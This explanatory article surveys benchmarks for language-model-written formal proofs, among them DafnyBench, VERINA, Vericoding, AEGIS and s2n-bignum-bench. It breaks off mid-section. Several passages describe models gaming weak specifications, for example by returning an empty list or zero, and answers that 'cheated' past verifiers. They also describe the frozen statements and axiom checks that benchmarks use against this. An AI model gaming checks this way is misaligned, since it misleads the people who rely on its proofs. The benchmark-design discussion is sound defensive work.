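# Benchmarks for Formal Verification Proofs Written by Language Models, and How They Are Built from Real Software

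## What a formal verification proof is, and what a benchmark task contains

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Someone writes a *specification*, which states in a formal language exactly what the program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a computer checks the proof. The method is decades old, but most software isn't verified because writing the proofs takes far more work than writing the program. Language models might change that by writing the proofs, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well they do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring the answers.

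Interest has grown because models now write so much of the code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Technology professionals surveyed by the firm Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Human reviewers are struggling to check all this code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents lengthened review times and raised the share of code updates that needed revision.

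A machine-checked proof could take over part of that checking, but so far such proofs have been too expensive. The core of the seL4 operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, has a complete proof of correctness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that experts spent years on its specification before any proof mattered. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, cost has confined formal verification to a handful of projects.

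### From a test to a proof

A programmer can test a function that sorts a list of numbers by running it on a few lists and checking, for example, that [3, 1, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3]. Tests like this take little effort and catch a lot of bugs. But there are infinitely many lists, and the function might still go wrong on one that nobody tried, such as a list with a repeated number. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security hole that went unnoticed in the Bash shell for 25 years.

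A proof covers every list at once. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts the difference as one between confidence and a guarantee, though he regards the two methods as complementary. De Moura created Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for writing proofs. Here is a sorting function in Lean:

```lean
def insertInto (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
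  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: insertInto x ys

def sortList : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | y :: ys => insertInto y (sortList ys)
```

`[]` stands for the empty list, and `y :: ys` for a list that starts with the number `y` and continues with the list `ys`. The first function puts `x` in front of the first number that is at least as large as `x`. The second sorts everything after the first number of the list and then inserts that number into the sorted result.

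A first attempt at a specification might be that the output is sorted. As a Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem sortList_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sortList xs) := by
  sorry
```

The middle line means that every number in the output is less than or equal to every number after it. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. Lean will process the file with a warning, but the statement is still unproved. Many benchmark tasks look like this, and the model's job is to replace `sorry` with a proof.

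The proof goes by induction. First show the claim for the empty list, then show that if it holds for a list `ys`, it also holds for that list with one more number in front. The empty list has nothing in it to be out of order. For `y :: ys`, assume that `sortList ys` is sorted. The function inserts `y` into that sorted list, so what remains is a lemma, a smaller theorem that helps to prove the main one: inserting a number into a sorted list gives a sorted list. With that lemma under the name `insertInto_sorted`, the following lines replace `sorry`:

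```lean
  induction xs with
  | nil => exact List.Pairwise.nil
  | cons y ys ih => exact insertInto_sorted y (sortList ys) ih
```

Proving the lemma takes most of the work. Suppose `x` is inserted into a sorted list `y :: ys`. If `x ≤ y`, then `x` goes first, and it is no larger than anything after it because `y` is no larger than anything in `ys`. Otherwise `y` stays first and `x` is inserted into `ys`. A second induction shows that the new tail is sorted, but the proof must also show that `y` is no larger than anything in that tail. This requires another lemma, which states that the new tail contains exactly `x` and the numbers in `ys`. *Week 9*, a chapter of Kevin Sullivan's online Lean course, works through the whole proof for this algorithm, and the helper lemmas take up most of it.

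### A correct proof of the wrong thing

There is a hole in the specification, though. Consider this function:

```lean
def alwaysEmpty (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem alwaysEmpty_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (alwaysEmpty xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The empty list is sorted, so the theorem is true and Lean correctly accepts the one-line proof, even though the function is useless. Teachers know this kind of specification mistake well. Course notes from the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* give another example, a loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on.

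What the specification lacks is a condition that the output is a permutation of the input:

```lean
theorem sortList_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sortList xs) ∧
    List.Perm (sortList xs) xs := by
  sorry
```

`List.Perm` holds when two lists contain the same numbers, each the same number of times. The quicksort *Case Study* in a tutorial for F*, another verification language, starts from a specification that omits the counts, so a function can satisfy it while keeping only one copy of a repeated number. The permutation condition is not enough by itself, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to audit some of its harder benchmark problems, dropping the clauses of a specification one at a time and proving that each omission allows some unintended behaviour.

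Even the corrected theorem puts no limit on running time, so a very slow sorting method can still satisfy it.

A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus point out that no proof checker can establish whether the specification captures what people wanted, or whether the formal model matches the program they run. The second question does not arise for `sortList`, because the Lean text is itself the program. It does arise when a person or a language model translates C or TypeScript into Lean and the proof is about the translation. *Faithfulness* means how well a formal statement matches the behaviour or requirement it is meant to express.

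An extreme failure is a *vacuous statement*, which is true only because its assumptions can never hold. If the theorem above also assumed that `xs` has fewer than zero elements, it would be provable for any function.

Serious work also has gaps, though milder ones. De Moura describes a compression library that an AI agent rewrote in Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In April 2026 the blog post *who watches the watchers* reported that random testing of lean-zip, a verified library of this sort, had found a denial-of-service bug. The code that reads archive files used a size field from the file without checking it. A proof that decompression reverses compression covers only data that the library compressed itself, so it does not protect against files made by an attacker.

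### Kernels and solvers

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are *proof assistants*, systems in which people or models write proofs and the computer checks them step by step. A small program called the *kernel* does the checking and accepts or rejects each proof. The words `induction` and `exact` in the proof above are *tactics*, commands that build pieces of a proof. According to the Lean manual, every tactic produces a term that the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Proofs written by a language model are unusually convenient to grade because the kernel checks them in the same way, and nobody has to trust the model, or even read the proof, to know whether the proof is valid.

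In Lean and Rocq, the tactics write out a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks, as *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains. In HOL Light, only the kernel's functions can create a value of the type "theorem", so any value of that type has already been proved. Small kernels are easier to get right, but they can still have bugs. Lean (2026) fixed one in July that let a malicious program get any statement accepted.

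Dafny and Verus work differently. They are *automatic verifiers*: the programmer writes the specification next to the code, and the tool turns both into logical formulas and hands them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs without help. (Dafny is a language of its own; Verus checks programs in Rust.) In Dafny the contract for the sorting function looks like this:

```dafny
method SortList(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
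  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The two `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which the output must satisfy, and they match the two halves of the Lean theorem. A specification can also have *preconditions*, which the input must satisfy. Sorting needs none. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array, which needs k to be smaller than the array's size.

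If the code sorts with a loop, the programmer must also supply a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true from one pass to the next. In this case, the invariant is that the numbers handled so far are in order and are exactly those taken from the input. Dafny uses it to compute several *verification conditions*, which state that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies both postconditions when the loop ends. If the solver proves them all, the program counts as verified without anyone writing out the individual steps. *Proof obligation* is the broader term for any statement that must be proved before a program counts as verified, in either kind of system.

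But no solver can settle every such formula, so it may run forever or return "unknown" on a true condition, as Zhao and colleagues point out. De Moura says these proofs often break when the solver is updated, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. Ye and colleagues also call them brittle and hard to debug. Both sources may favor Lean, which de Moura created and Ye and colleagues chose. Users of an automatic verifier must also trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are much more software than a proof assistant's small kernel. With a proof assistant, however, the writer has to find the steps of the proof, and one badly chosen tactic can lead to a dead end.

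Zhao and colleagues show the contrast by verifying one small search function in three languages. The Dafny version needs loop invariants and one extra assertion. The Verus version also needs explicit conversions between Rust's machine integers and mathematical integers, and the Lean proof goes through each case.

### The parts of a task

A benchmark task packages a problem like the sorting theorem so that a program can hand it out and grade the answer.

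| Part | What it is | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program to verify | `insertInto` and `sortList` |
| Specification | What the program must do | The statement of `sortList_correct` |
| Context | Definitions, libraries and earlier lemmas that the proof may use | Lean's list library, with `Pairwise` and `Perm` |
| Placeholder | The gap that the model must fill | `sorry` |
| Checker | The tool that accepts or rejects the answer | Lean, with its kernel |
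| Time limit | How long the checker may run on one answer | A few seconds would be plenty |

The *harness* is the software that gives the tasks to the model, runs the tools and grades the answers. The theorem is usually a *frozen statement*, which the model may prove but not edit, so that it cannot swap in an easier one. The harness also needs an *axiom check*, which tests whether the proof rests on assumptions that the benchmark does not allow. According to the Lean manual, a leftover `sorry` counts as such an assumption, and a single command reveals it even when it is in a lemma that the proof uses. There are subtler ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

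The tasks in *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) have the same parts. Their theorems come from HOL Light proofs about Amazon's cryptographic code. For each problem, one file holds the statement to prove and another sets up the context. In the context file, a placeholder called CHEAT_TAC replaces each original proof so that the model cannot copy from nearby proofs. The harness returns one of five verdicts: OK, FAIL, CHEATING, TIMEOUT or ERROR. The time limit needs care because HOL Light checks some of these proofs in milliseconds and others in hours. Each problem has a known proof, called the *reference proof*, but any other proof that passes the checks also counts. If the reference proofs are public, they may be in a model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

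Sometimes the statement in a task is false. For example, if `insertInto` mistakenly used `≥` instead of `≤`, `sortList` would turn [1, 2] into [2, 1], and `sortList_correct` would be impossible to prove. It would still be useful for a model to prove that the statement is false, with [1, 2] as the counterexample. Such a proof is called a *refutation*, and some benchmarks give credit for it. A task is *proved* when the model proves the original statement, and *resolved* when the model either proves or refutes it.

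### Three jobs for the model

Benchmarks also differ in how much they leave to the model. In the narrowest tasks, the code and specification are fixed and the model writes only the proof. In others, the model is given the specification and writes both the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues call this *vericoding*, and they let the model revise its code if a different version is easier to prove correct. In the broadest tasks, the model starts from a description in ordinary language and writes the specification, code and proof. Any of these tasks may allow several attempts. A common score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

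When the code is fixed, the weak sorting specification makes the proof easier and the result less informative, but `sortList` still sorts. When the model also writes the code, it can return the empty list and get full marks. Some benchmarks therefore add a check after the proof passes. Bursuc and colleagues run hidden unit tests on the finished code for some of their Lean tasks, and Zhao and colleagues ask a language model whether the code implements the algorithm in the problem description.

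When the model writes the specification, it may write a weak one, and a proof against that would mean little. Ye and colleagues therefore require the proof to use the benchmark's *reference specification*, and they grade the model's specification separately. They check whether the model's postcondition admits only outputs that the reference admits, and whether it admits all of them. For a sorting task, "the output is sorted" fails the first test because it admits the empty list whatever the input. A postcondition that requires a sorted permutation of the input but also bans repeated numbers passes the first test and fails the second, because it rejects the right answer for [2, 2].

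## Benchmarks made from programming exercises: DafnyBench, VERINA, Vericoding and AEGIS

Few programs come with proofs, so the people who built the first benchmarks used what was plentiful: textbook exercises, interview puzzles, students' homework and code on GitHub. *P³* (2026) compares seven benchmarks for verified code and finds that all of them draw on hand-picked single-function problems or existing collections of annotated programs. In 2025 models failed most of the Lean tasks in these benchmarks, but by October 2026 the best systems could solve nearly all of them. AEGIS, a newer benchmark, starts from similar puzzles but is much harder because its proofs are about translated Rust code.

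### Filling in the hints: DafnyBench

Before June 2024, the largest sets of verified Dafny programs for testing models held fewer than 200 programs each. Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 782 programs in *DafnyBench*. They downloaded every public Dafny file that was on GitHub by the end of 2023, about 15,000 files, of which only about 5,000 were distinct. They ran Dafny on those and removed any that failed to verify, had no postconditions or contained no hints. This left 556 programs, and the other 226 came from two earlier sets of simple exercises.

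In DafnyBench, hints are loop invariants and assertions, which state facts that hold at one point in the code. Loughridge and colleagues deleted all the hints without marking where they had been, and the model had to write enough back for Dafny to verify the program. For example, one program searches an array from the left for an element with a certain property, and Dafny can't verify it without an invariant stating that no element passed so far has that property. An answer fails if it changes a precondition or postcondition, or if it uses a Dafny command that switches off checking.

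The best of five models, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the programs. It had up to ten tries at each and saw Dafny's error message after every failure. But Dafny verified 26.9% of the programs with no hints. If Claude succeeded on all of those, its success rate on the rest was about 56%.

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues ran the same test with newer models and reported 96%, counting a program as solved if any of their models solved it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, which is the fairer comparison with 68%. Some of the rise may come from contamination, because most of the programs had been on GitHub with their hints in place. Loughridge and colleagues pointed out this risk themselves.

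### Puzzles turned into theorems: FVAPPS, CLEVER and VERINA

In DafnyBench the program already exists. Three benchmarks from 2025 go further and have the model write programs too, all in Lean.

Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, made the first of them, FVAPPS, almost entirely by machine. They started from APPS, a set of 10,000 Python puzzles of the kind companies use in job interviews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests for general properties of each puzzle's solution, then turned the tests into Lean theorems without proofs. This produced 4,715 tasks, with a median of four theorems each. In each task, the model being tested has to write the function and prove the theorems about it. For 2,089 tasks, Sonnet also found a Lean solution that passed simple unit tests, and for 1,083 of those, random testing found no counterexample to the theorems.

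Dougherty and Mehta tested models on about 100 of the tasks, which contained 406 theorems in total. Sonnet proved 30% of the theorems and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%. A human volunteer spent ten hours on a single task and finished the function but did not prove any of its theorems.

That task is about buying an election. Some voters want money, others will follow once enough people have been won over, and the function must compute the lowest total cost. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that a function that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems in the task. One requires that the cost is not negative, another that it is no more than the sum of all the prices, and the other two cover cases where the right answer is 0. The theorems are too weak in the same way as the sorting specification that the empty list satisfies. Unit tests would catch the function that always returns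 0.

Thakur and colleagues wrote the specifications for their own benchmark, CLEVER, by hand. Its 161 tasks come from HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short Python exercises. The other three didn't translate to Lean, one because it needs a standard hashing function that no common Lean library offered. Writing a specification took about 25 minutes on average, and a colleague's review took another 15.

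A model working on CLEVER starts from a description in English and has four things to write:

- a specification
- a proof that this specification is equivalent to the reference specification, which the model did not see while writing its own
- a program
- a proof that the program meets the reference specification

Thakur and colleagues also worded the reference specifications so that a model could not copy one and use it as the program. For the task of adding two integers `x` and `y`, the reference specification is that the result minus `x` minus `y` is zero. That task was the only one that any model completed from start to finish within the ten-minute limit, so the top score at release was 1 out of 161.

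VERINA also appeared in May 2025. Ye and colleagues translated 108 of its 189 tasks from two sets of Dafny exercises. The other 81 came from students in a theorem-proving course, who had used Lean to solve problems from sites such as LeetCode. Models did worse on the students' tasks. VERINA tests the writing of code, specifications and proofs separately as well as together, which shows where models fail. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but it proved only 4.9% of the theorems in one attempt. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, proved 11.2%. The best result after 64 rounds of revision, with Lean's error messages as feedback, was 20.1%.

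Ye and colleagues ran tests on all 189 programs and specifications, and at least two of them reviewed each task. But they wrote reference proofs for only 46 of the tasks, so for most of the theorems nobody had shown that a proof existed.

### One set in three languages: Vericoding and AlgoVeri

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues pooled most of these sources into a benchmark called Vericoding. It has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many problems appear in two or three languages, so the number of distinct problems is far smaller. FVAPPS supplies 4,715 of the Lean tasks. The new material includes tasks based on the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on.

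To make a task, Bursuc and colleagues took an existing problem and removed the program and any proofs. A language model then translated the specification into the other languages, and a language model judged whether each translation kept the meaning. After further checks, 10,868 tasks were suitable for experiments. The model being tested writes both the code and the proof without an English description, and has five attempts on most tasks.

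The headline results were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures also count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The Lean figure leaves out the FVAPPS tasks, whose specifications are weaker. The table also gives results for the best single models and two results from AlgoVeri, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026.

| Tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
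|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Vericoding, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Part of the gap between Dafny and Lean comes from Dafny's solver. The blog post *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* describes a VERINA program that adds 3 to one element of an array and overwrites another. The specification requires that these two elements have the right values and that the rest are unchanged. According to the post, a tool like Dafny could verify this automatically, but Claude failed to find the lengthy Lean proof. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that training matters too, since most of the Lean that models learn from is mathematics.

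But Vericoding can't show how large the gap is, because the tasks differ between languages. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same problem might need a full proof of correctness in one language and only a check of array bounds in another. Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the solved tasks and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

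AlgoVeri addresses this with 77 textbook algorithms, such as finding the maximum flow through a network, for which experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Models still score much higher in Dafny. Whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash scored three times as high in Verus as in Lean, while GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both. The comparison may still be a little unfair to Lean, because matching the specifications meant writing some of them in a style that doesn't suit it. The AlgoVeri scores also exclude answers that passed the verifier but cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the task required. This lowered Gemini's Dafny score from 55.8% to 40.3%.

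Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, soon improved on the Vericoding scores by running GPT-5.4 as an agent on 423 of the Lean tasks. With up to 50 model calls per task and a search tool for Lean's mathematics library, it solved 95.0%. Yao also reran the original procedure, which allows only a handful of attempts, on recent American models without extended reasoning. They scored about the same as the previous generation, so much of the improvement seems to come from giving the model more steps and better tools.

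### Proved and resolved

VERINA's scores rose even faster, though the later ones don't all measure the same thing. In December 2025 the company Harmonic tested its prover, Aristotle, on the 189 theorems. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, announced that it had proved 160 of them (84.7%) and shown 23 others to be false. The 96.8% in the title includes both groups, 183 theorems in all.

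Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives one of the refutations. The program in that task returns the `k` most frequent numbers in a list. If two numbers occur equally often, the specification requires the one that appears first in the list to come first in the output. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with `k` equal to 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the program's answer breaks the rule for ties, so the theorem is false.

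If all 23 refutations are correct, at most 166 of the original theorems can be proved, so a perfect prover would score 87.8% when only proofs count and 100% when refutations count too. The 4.9% from May 2025 counts only proofs, so it should be compared with 84.7%. The effort also differs, because a refutation may need just one counterexample that Lean can check by running the program, while a proof has to cover every possible input.

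Specialised systems also contributed to these gains. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 16 revisions, did about as well on VERINA as the specialised provers that had scored around 11%, according to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark*. Later that year Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reported 100% for the company's own prover. In October a system called EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks. Unless someone had corrected the statements by then, a perfect score must include at least 23 refutations.

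### How EasyProver works

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a system built at Amazon Web Services around Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The team did not train the model further, and their contribution is the rest of the system.

A long proof attempt produces a lot of text, mostly failed steps and error messages, and a model can take in only so much at once. EasyProver spreads the work over many agents, each a separate run of the same model. An agent that is stuck can start several others and give each a lemma to prove or a different approach to try. Each new agent has its own copy of the project, begins with an empty history, and can start further agents. When it finishes, it sends back only its result, which may be a finished lemma, a counterexample or a partial finding. The agent that started it can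 use that result while the others are still working. Up to 64 agents started this way can run at once, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 in total.

EasyProver also saves space on individual steps. It runs many tactics on the same goal in parallel and shows the agent only one that works, so the agent doesn't have to try tactics one at a time and read each error. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), while the records of all the trials came to about 30,000 tokens.

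Agents cannot change the theorem statement. When an agent reports a proof, a separate program called Comparator recompiles the file and runs the axiom check. The proof counts only if it passes, and the first one to pass ends the search. The same rules apply to refutations.

EasyProver also resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean and 597 of the 600 in NTP4VC, a set of proof obligations from real software. It is unclear how much EasyProver contributed to these results, because Ganguly and colleagues did not run Fable 5 with Lean as an ordinary tool and without the rest of the system. The model might have done nearly as well that way. They also didn't test EasyProver's parts separately, because each test would have required rerunning all the benchmarks.

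EasyProver's weakest result was on CLEVER, where it resolved 113 tasks. Only 143 of the benchmark's 161 tasks would translate to the version of Lean that EasyProver uses, and the published score of 79.0% is a fair summary of those. It isn't directly comparable with other systems' CLEVER scores, which cover all 161 tasks. Out of all 161, EasyProver's score would be 70.2% if it failed the 18 missing tasks and 81.4% if it resolved them all.

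The score of 113 also isn't comparable with the single task that models completed in 2025. Ganguly and colleagues compare 113 with results for the proof step alone, whereas the 2025 score also required the model to write the specification and the program. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports the closest later test, which ran three coding agents through the whole of CLEVER. Under the benchmark's own rule, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the reference specifications to be faulty. By their own count, which excludes tasks with unsound premises, the best agent succeeded on 96.2%.

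### AEGIS

With so few unsolved tasks left, Ganguly and colleagues built a new set of tests, AEGIS, which a pipeline generates without human experts:

1. An agent writes a Rust solution to a LeetCode problem, and the solution must pass the problem's tests.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into Lean.
3. Lean runs the translated program on the same test inputs. If any output differs from the Rust program's, the pipeline drops the program.
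4. A second agent reads the problem and the Lean program and writes theorem statements about it. Some are meant to be true. Others are meant to be false, such as a claim with a precondition missing. The pipeline removes duplicates and trivial or vacuous statements.
5. The pipeline freezes each remaining statement, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute it.

Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 made it through the first three steps, and the fourth step produced 11,533 statements about them. Matching outputs are good evidence that a translation is faithful, but they don't prove it. The theorems are about the Lean program.

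Ganguly and colleagues tried EasyProver on a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. The sample excluded statements that were meant to be false and those that random testing had already refuted. EasyProver proved 1,054 of them, or 52.7%. It proved 66.7% of the statements from problems that LeetCode rates as easy and 37.6% of those from hard problems. Among the kinds of statement, it did best on those about edge cases, proving 84.1%.

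EasyProver neither proved nor refuted 943 of the others. Some of these may be false, since a language model wrote them and random testing can miss a rare counterexample, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The time limit also affects the score. So far, EasyProver is the only system with a published score on AEGIS.

Even simple translated programs are hard to reason about. The `sortList` function from the first section works on natural numbers, which have no upper limit. A number in Rust has a fixed size, such as 64 bits, so adding to it can overflow. Aeneas therefore turns even `i + 1` into an operation that returns either a number or a failure, and the proof has to rule out failure every time. The same goes for reading an array element, because the index might be out of range.

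Loops take more work to verify than recursion. `sortList` calls itself on a shorter list, so a proof by induction can follow its definition. Most Rust solutions use loops instead, and Aeneas translates each loop into two Lean definitions. One performs a single pass, and the other repeats it while carrying along every variable that changes. For each loop, the prover has to find an invariant and show that the loop ends.

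Rust programs also overwrite data in place, which is called mutation. Values in Lean never change, so Aeneas represents an assignment to an array element as a function that builds a new array with that element replaced. Swapping two elements takes two of these replacements. The proof must then show that the new array is as long as the old one to establish that the next index is still in range.

One of the AEGIS programs sorts the integers in even positions of a list in increasing order and those in odd positions in decreasing order, then puts them back together. The Rust version has 67 lines, and Aeneas turns it into 281 lines of Lean with six loops. The theorem to prove is only that the program finishes without failing and returns as many numbers as it received, not that any of them are sorted. The file with EasyProver's proof is still 336 lines long. The program's last loop reads from two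 temporary arrays, and to show that those reads are safe, the proof has to track the exact length of both arrays through all the earlier loops, including the ones that sort them.

The typical proof file in the sample has 104 lines, and the longest has 1,167. EasyProver could not prove the merge sort theorem within its 30-minute limit. The program has 66 lines of Rust, and the theorem is only that it always finishes without an error, but the translation has eight loops with array positions that depend on one another.

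All of these programs are single functions that work on simple data such as numbers, lists and trees. Ganguly and colleagues left out problems that need hash tables or objects that keep state between calls, because their pipeline can't handle them.

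## Cryptographic assembly code at Amazon: s2n-bignum-bench

Rao and colleagues built s2n-bignum-bench from finished proofs, rather than from puzzles like the benchmarks in the previous section. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had already used HOL Light to prove that s2n-bignum, a library of low-level cryptographic code, is correct. Rao and colleagues took 2,284 theorems from that library and removed the proofs, and the model has to write new ones. Every theorem in the benchmark is therefore known to have a proof, unlike most of VERINA's theorems at release.

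GPT-5.3-Codex, the model tested, solved 5.3% of the problems at best, and none of the 859 about whole routines. But it had only one attempt at each problem and could not test its proofs. Engineers who gave another model more help got proofs of similar code within weeks.

### Very large numbers in assembly code

A processor does arithmetic in registers, which on most computers hold 64 bits each. Much of cryptography uses far larger numbers, known as bignums. The s2n-bignum library stores them as arrays of 64-bit "digits", so a 255-bit number takes up four. According to AWS's documentation for *s2n-bignum*, all the library's routines are in assembly language, which specifies individual processor instructions, and each routine has one version for ARM processors and another for x86. Engineers tune the routines by hand and with an automatic optimizer.

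This makes the code fast but hard to check by reading. Testing can't cover much either, because two 255-bit inputs have more than 10^153 possible combinations. John Harrison, who created HOL Light and works at AWS, lists the library's three aims as correctness, speed and security in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (2024). For security, the routines are "constant-time", meaning that the instructions they run and the memory addresses they use don't depend on the secret numbers, so an attacker can't work out a key by measuring how long a calculation takes.

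s2n-bignum is part of AWS-LC, a cryptographic library that carries out trillions of operations a day across AWS, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026).

### What a correctness proof must show

One of the routines, `bignum_mul_p25519`, multiplies two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 2^255 − 19, a prime number that the widely used Curve25519 is built on. With 7 in place of that prime, 5 times 4 would give 6, because 20 is two sevens and 6 left over. The specification has three main parts, shortened here:

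```
ensures arm
  (\s. ... bignum_from_memory(x,4) s = m ...)
  (\s. ... bignum_from_memory(z,4) s = (m * n) MOD p_25519)
  (MAYCHANGE ...)
```

The letter `s` stands for a state of the machine, meaning the contents of its registers, flags and memory. Flags are single bits that record, for example, whether an addition overflowed. The second line is the precondition. The code must be in memory, and the processor must be about to run the routine's first instruction. One register must hold the address to return to afterwards, and others must point to the two inputs and the output. The inputs, four digits each, have the values `m` and `n`.

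The third line is the postcondition. It requires that the processor has jumped back to the return address and that the output buffer `z` holds the right remainder.

The last line, called the frame condition, lists everything that may be different at the end: certain registers, the flags and the 32 bytes of the output buffer. Without it, the theorem could hold for a routine that computes the right answer but wipes out the calling program's data. The full theorem also assumes that the output buffer does not overlap the routine's code, since otherwise the routine could overwrite its own instructions.

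The theorem is about the exact bytes that the processor runs. Each proof file contains the machine code as a list of numbers, and HOL Light compares these with the file that the assembler produced, so the proof doesn't rely on the assembler being correct. In AEGIS, by contrast, the theorems are about a translation of the program.

However, the proof relies on a formal model of the processor, which AWS's engineers wrote by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. According to *Soundness of s2n-bignum Formal Verification*, a document in the library's repository, they test the model whenever the automatic checks on the code run. A program spends 30 minutes on eight processor cores picking random instructions, running each one on real hardware and in the model, and comparing the results.

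To prove a routine correct, HOL Light first steps through the routine's instructions with symbols in place of numbers. For example, if two registers hold `a` and `b` and the next instruction adds them, the result is `a + b`, or `a + b − 2^64` if the sum doesn't fit, and a flag records which. At the end, the output buffer holds a long formula in the digits of the inputs. The engineer must then prove that this formula equals `(m * n) MOD p_25519`, which is a problem in pure arithmetic.

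Even short routines need long proofs. `bignum_copy` uses 16 instructions to copy a number into another buffer and fill any remaining space with zeros. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) reports that its correctness proof is 180 lines long. The paper also describes a 1,033-instruction routine that finds inverses modulo 2^255 − 19. The proof that this routine is correct and constant-time is 2,633 lines long.

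Loops make the proofs more work, as they do in Dafny. In March 2026 AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* described the largest proof in the library up to then, for code that encrypts and decrypts stored data. The code's main loop handles five 16-byte blocks at a time. The engineers proved encryption separately for each case of fewer than five blocks. For longer inputs, they had to find a loop invariant that describes the registers, the memory and the tweak, a value that changes from block to block.

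The benchmark's correctness theorems don't cover timing and only partly cover memory safety, so a model could prove them all without showing that the code runs in constant time or is memory-safe. In the processor model, memory is one long array of bytes and every read succeeds, so a routine could read data outside its buffers and still meet its specification. Since late 2025, AWS has added separate proofs of constant-time behavior and memory safety, which according to *Soundness of s2n-bignum Formal Verification* now cover nearly every routine that AWS-LC uses.

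### Turning finished proofs into problems

HOL Light runs inside the programming language OCaml, and a theorem in one of its files is usually a call of the form `prove(goal, tactic)`, where the goal is the statement and the tactic is the proof script. This makes the two fairly easy to separate. Rao and colleagues extract the goal of each theorem in the library's files and use it as the frozen statement. They then rebuild the context, meaning the definitions and earlier lemmas that the theorem needs, and replace the proofs with the placeholder `CHEAT_TAC`. They also give each problem an identifier so that the harness can match answers to problems.

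CHEAT_TAC accepts any goal without a proof, so HOL Light can load the earlier lemmas without rerunning their proofs, which may take hours. A new proof can then use those lemmas as facts. Since AWS has already proved them, using CHEAT_TAC here doesn't add anything false to the context.

The 2,284 problems fall into five categories:

- 562 "generic" problems, which are general supporting lemmas
- 311 about bit vectors, the fixed-length strings of bits that processors work with
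- 552 about program state, meaning the contents of registers and memory
- 437 about the functional correctness of ARM routines
- 422 about the functional correctness of x86 routines

Only the last two categories, with 859 problems, contain theorems like the one about multiplication. The other 62% of the benchmark consists of lemmas that support such proofs. A model could therefore score 62% without verifying any routine, so the scores for each category matter more than the total.

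Rao and colleagues give one of De Morgan's laws as an example of a problem with two accepted proofs. In its simplest form, the law states that "not both p and q" means the same as "not p, or not q". In HOL Light this is:

```
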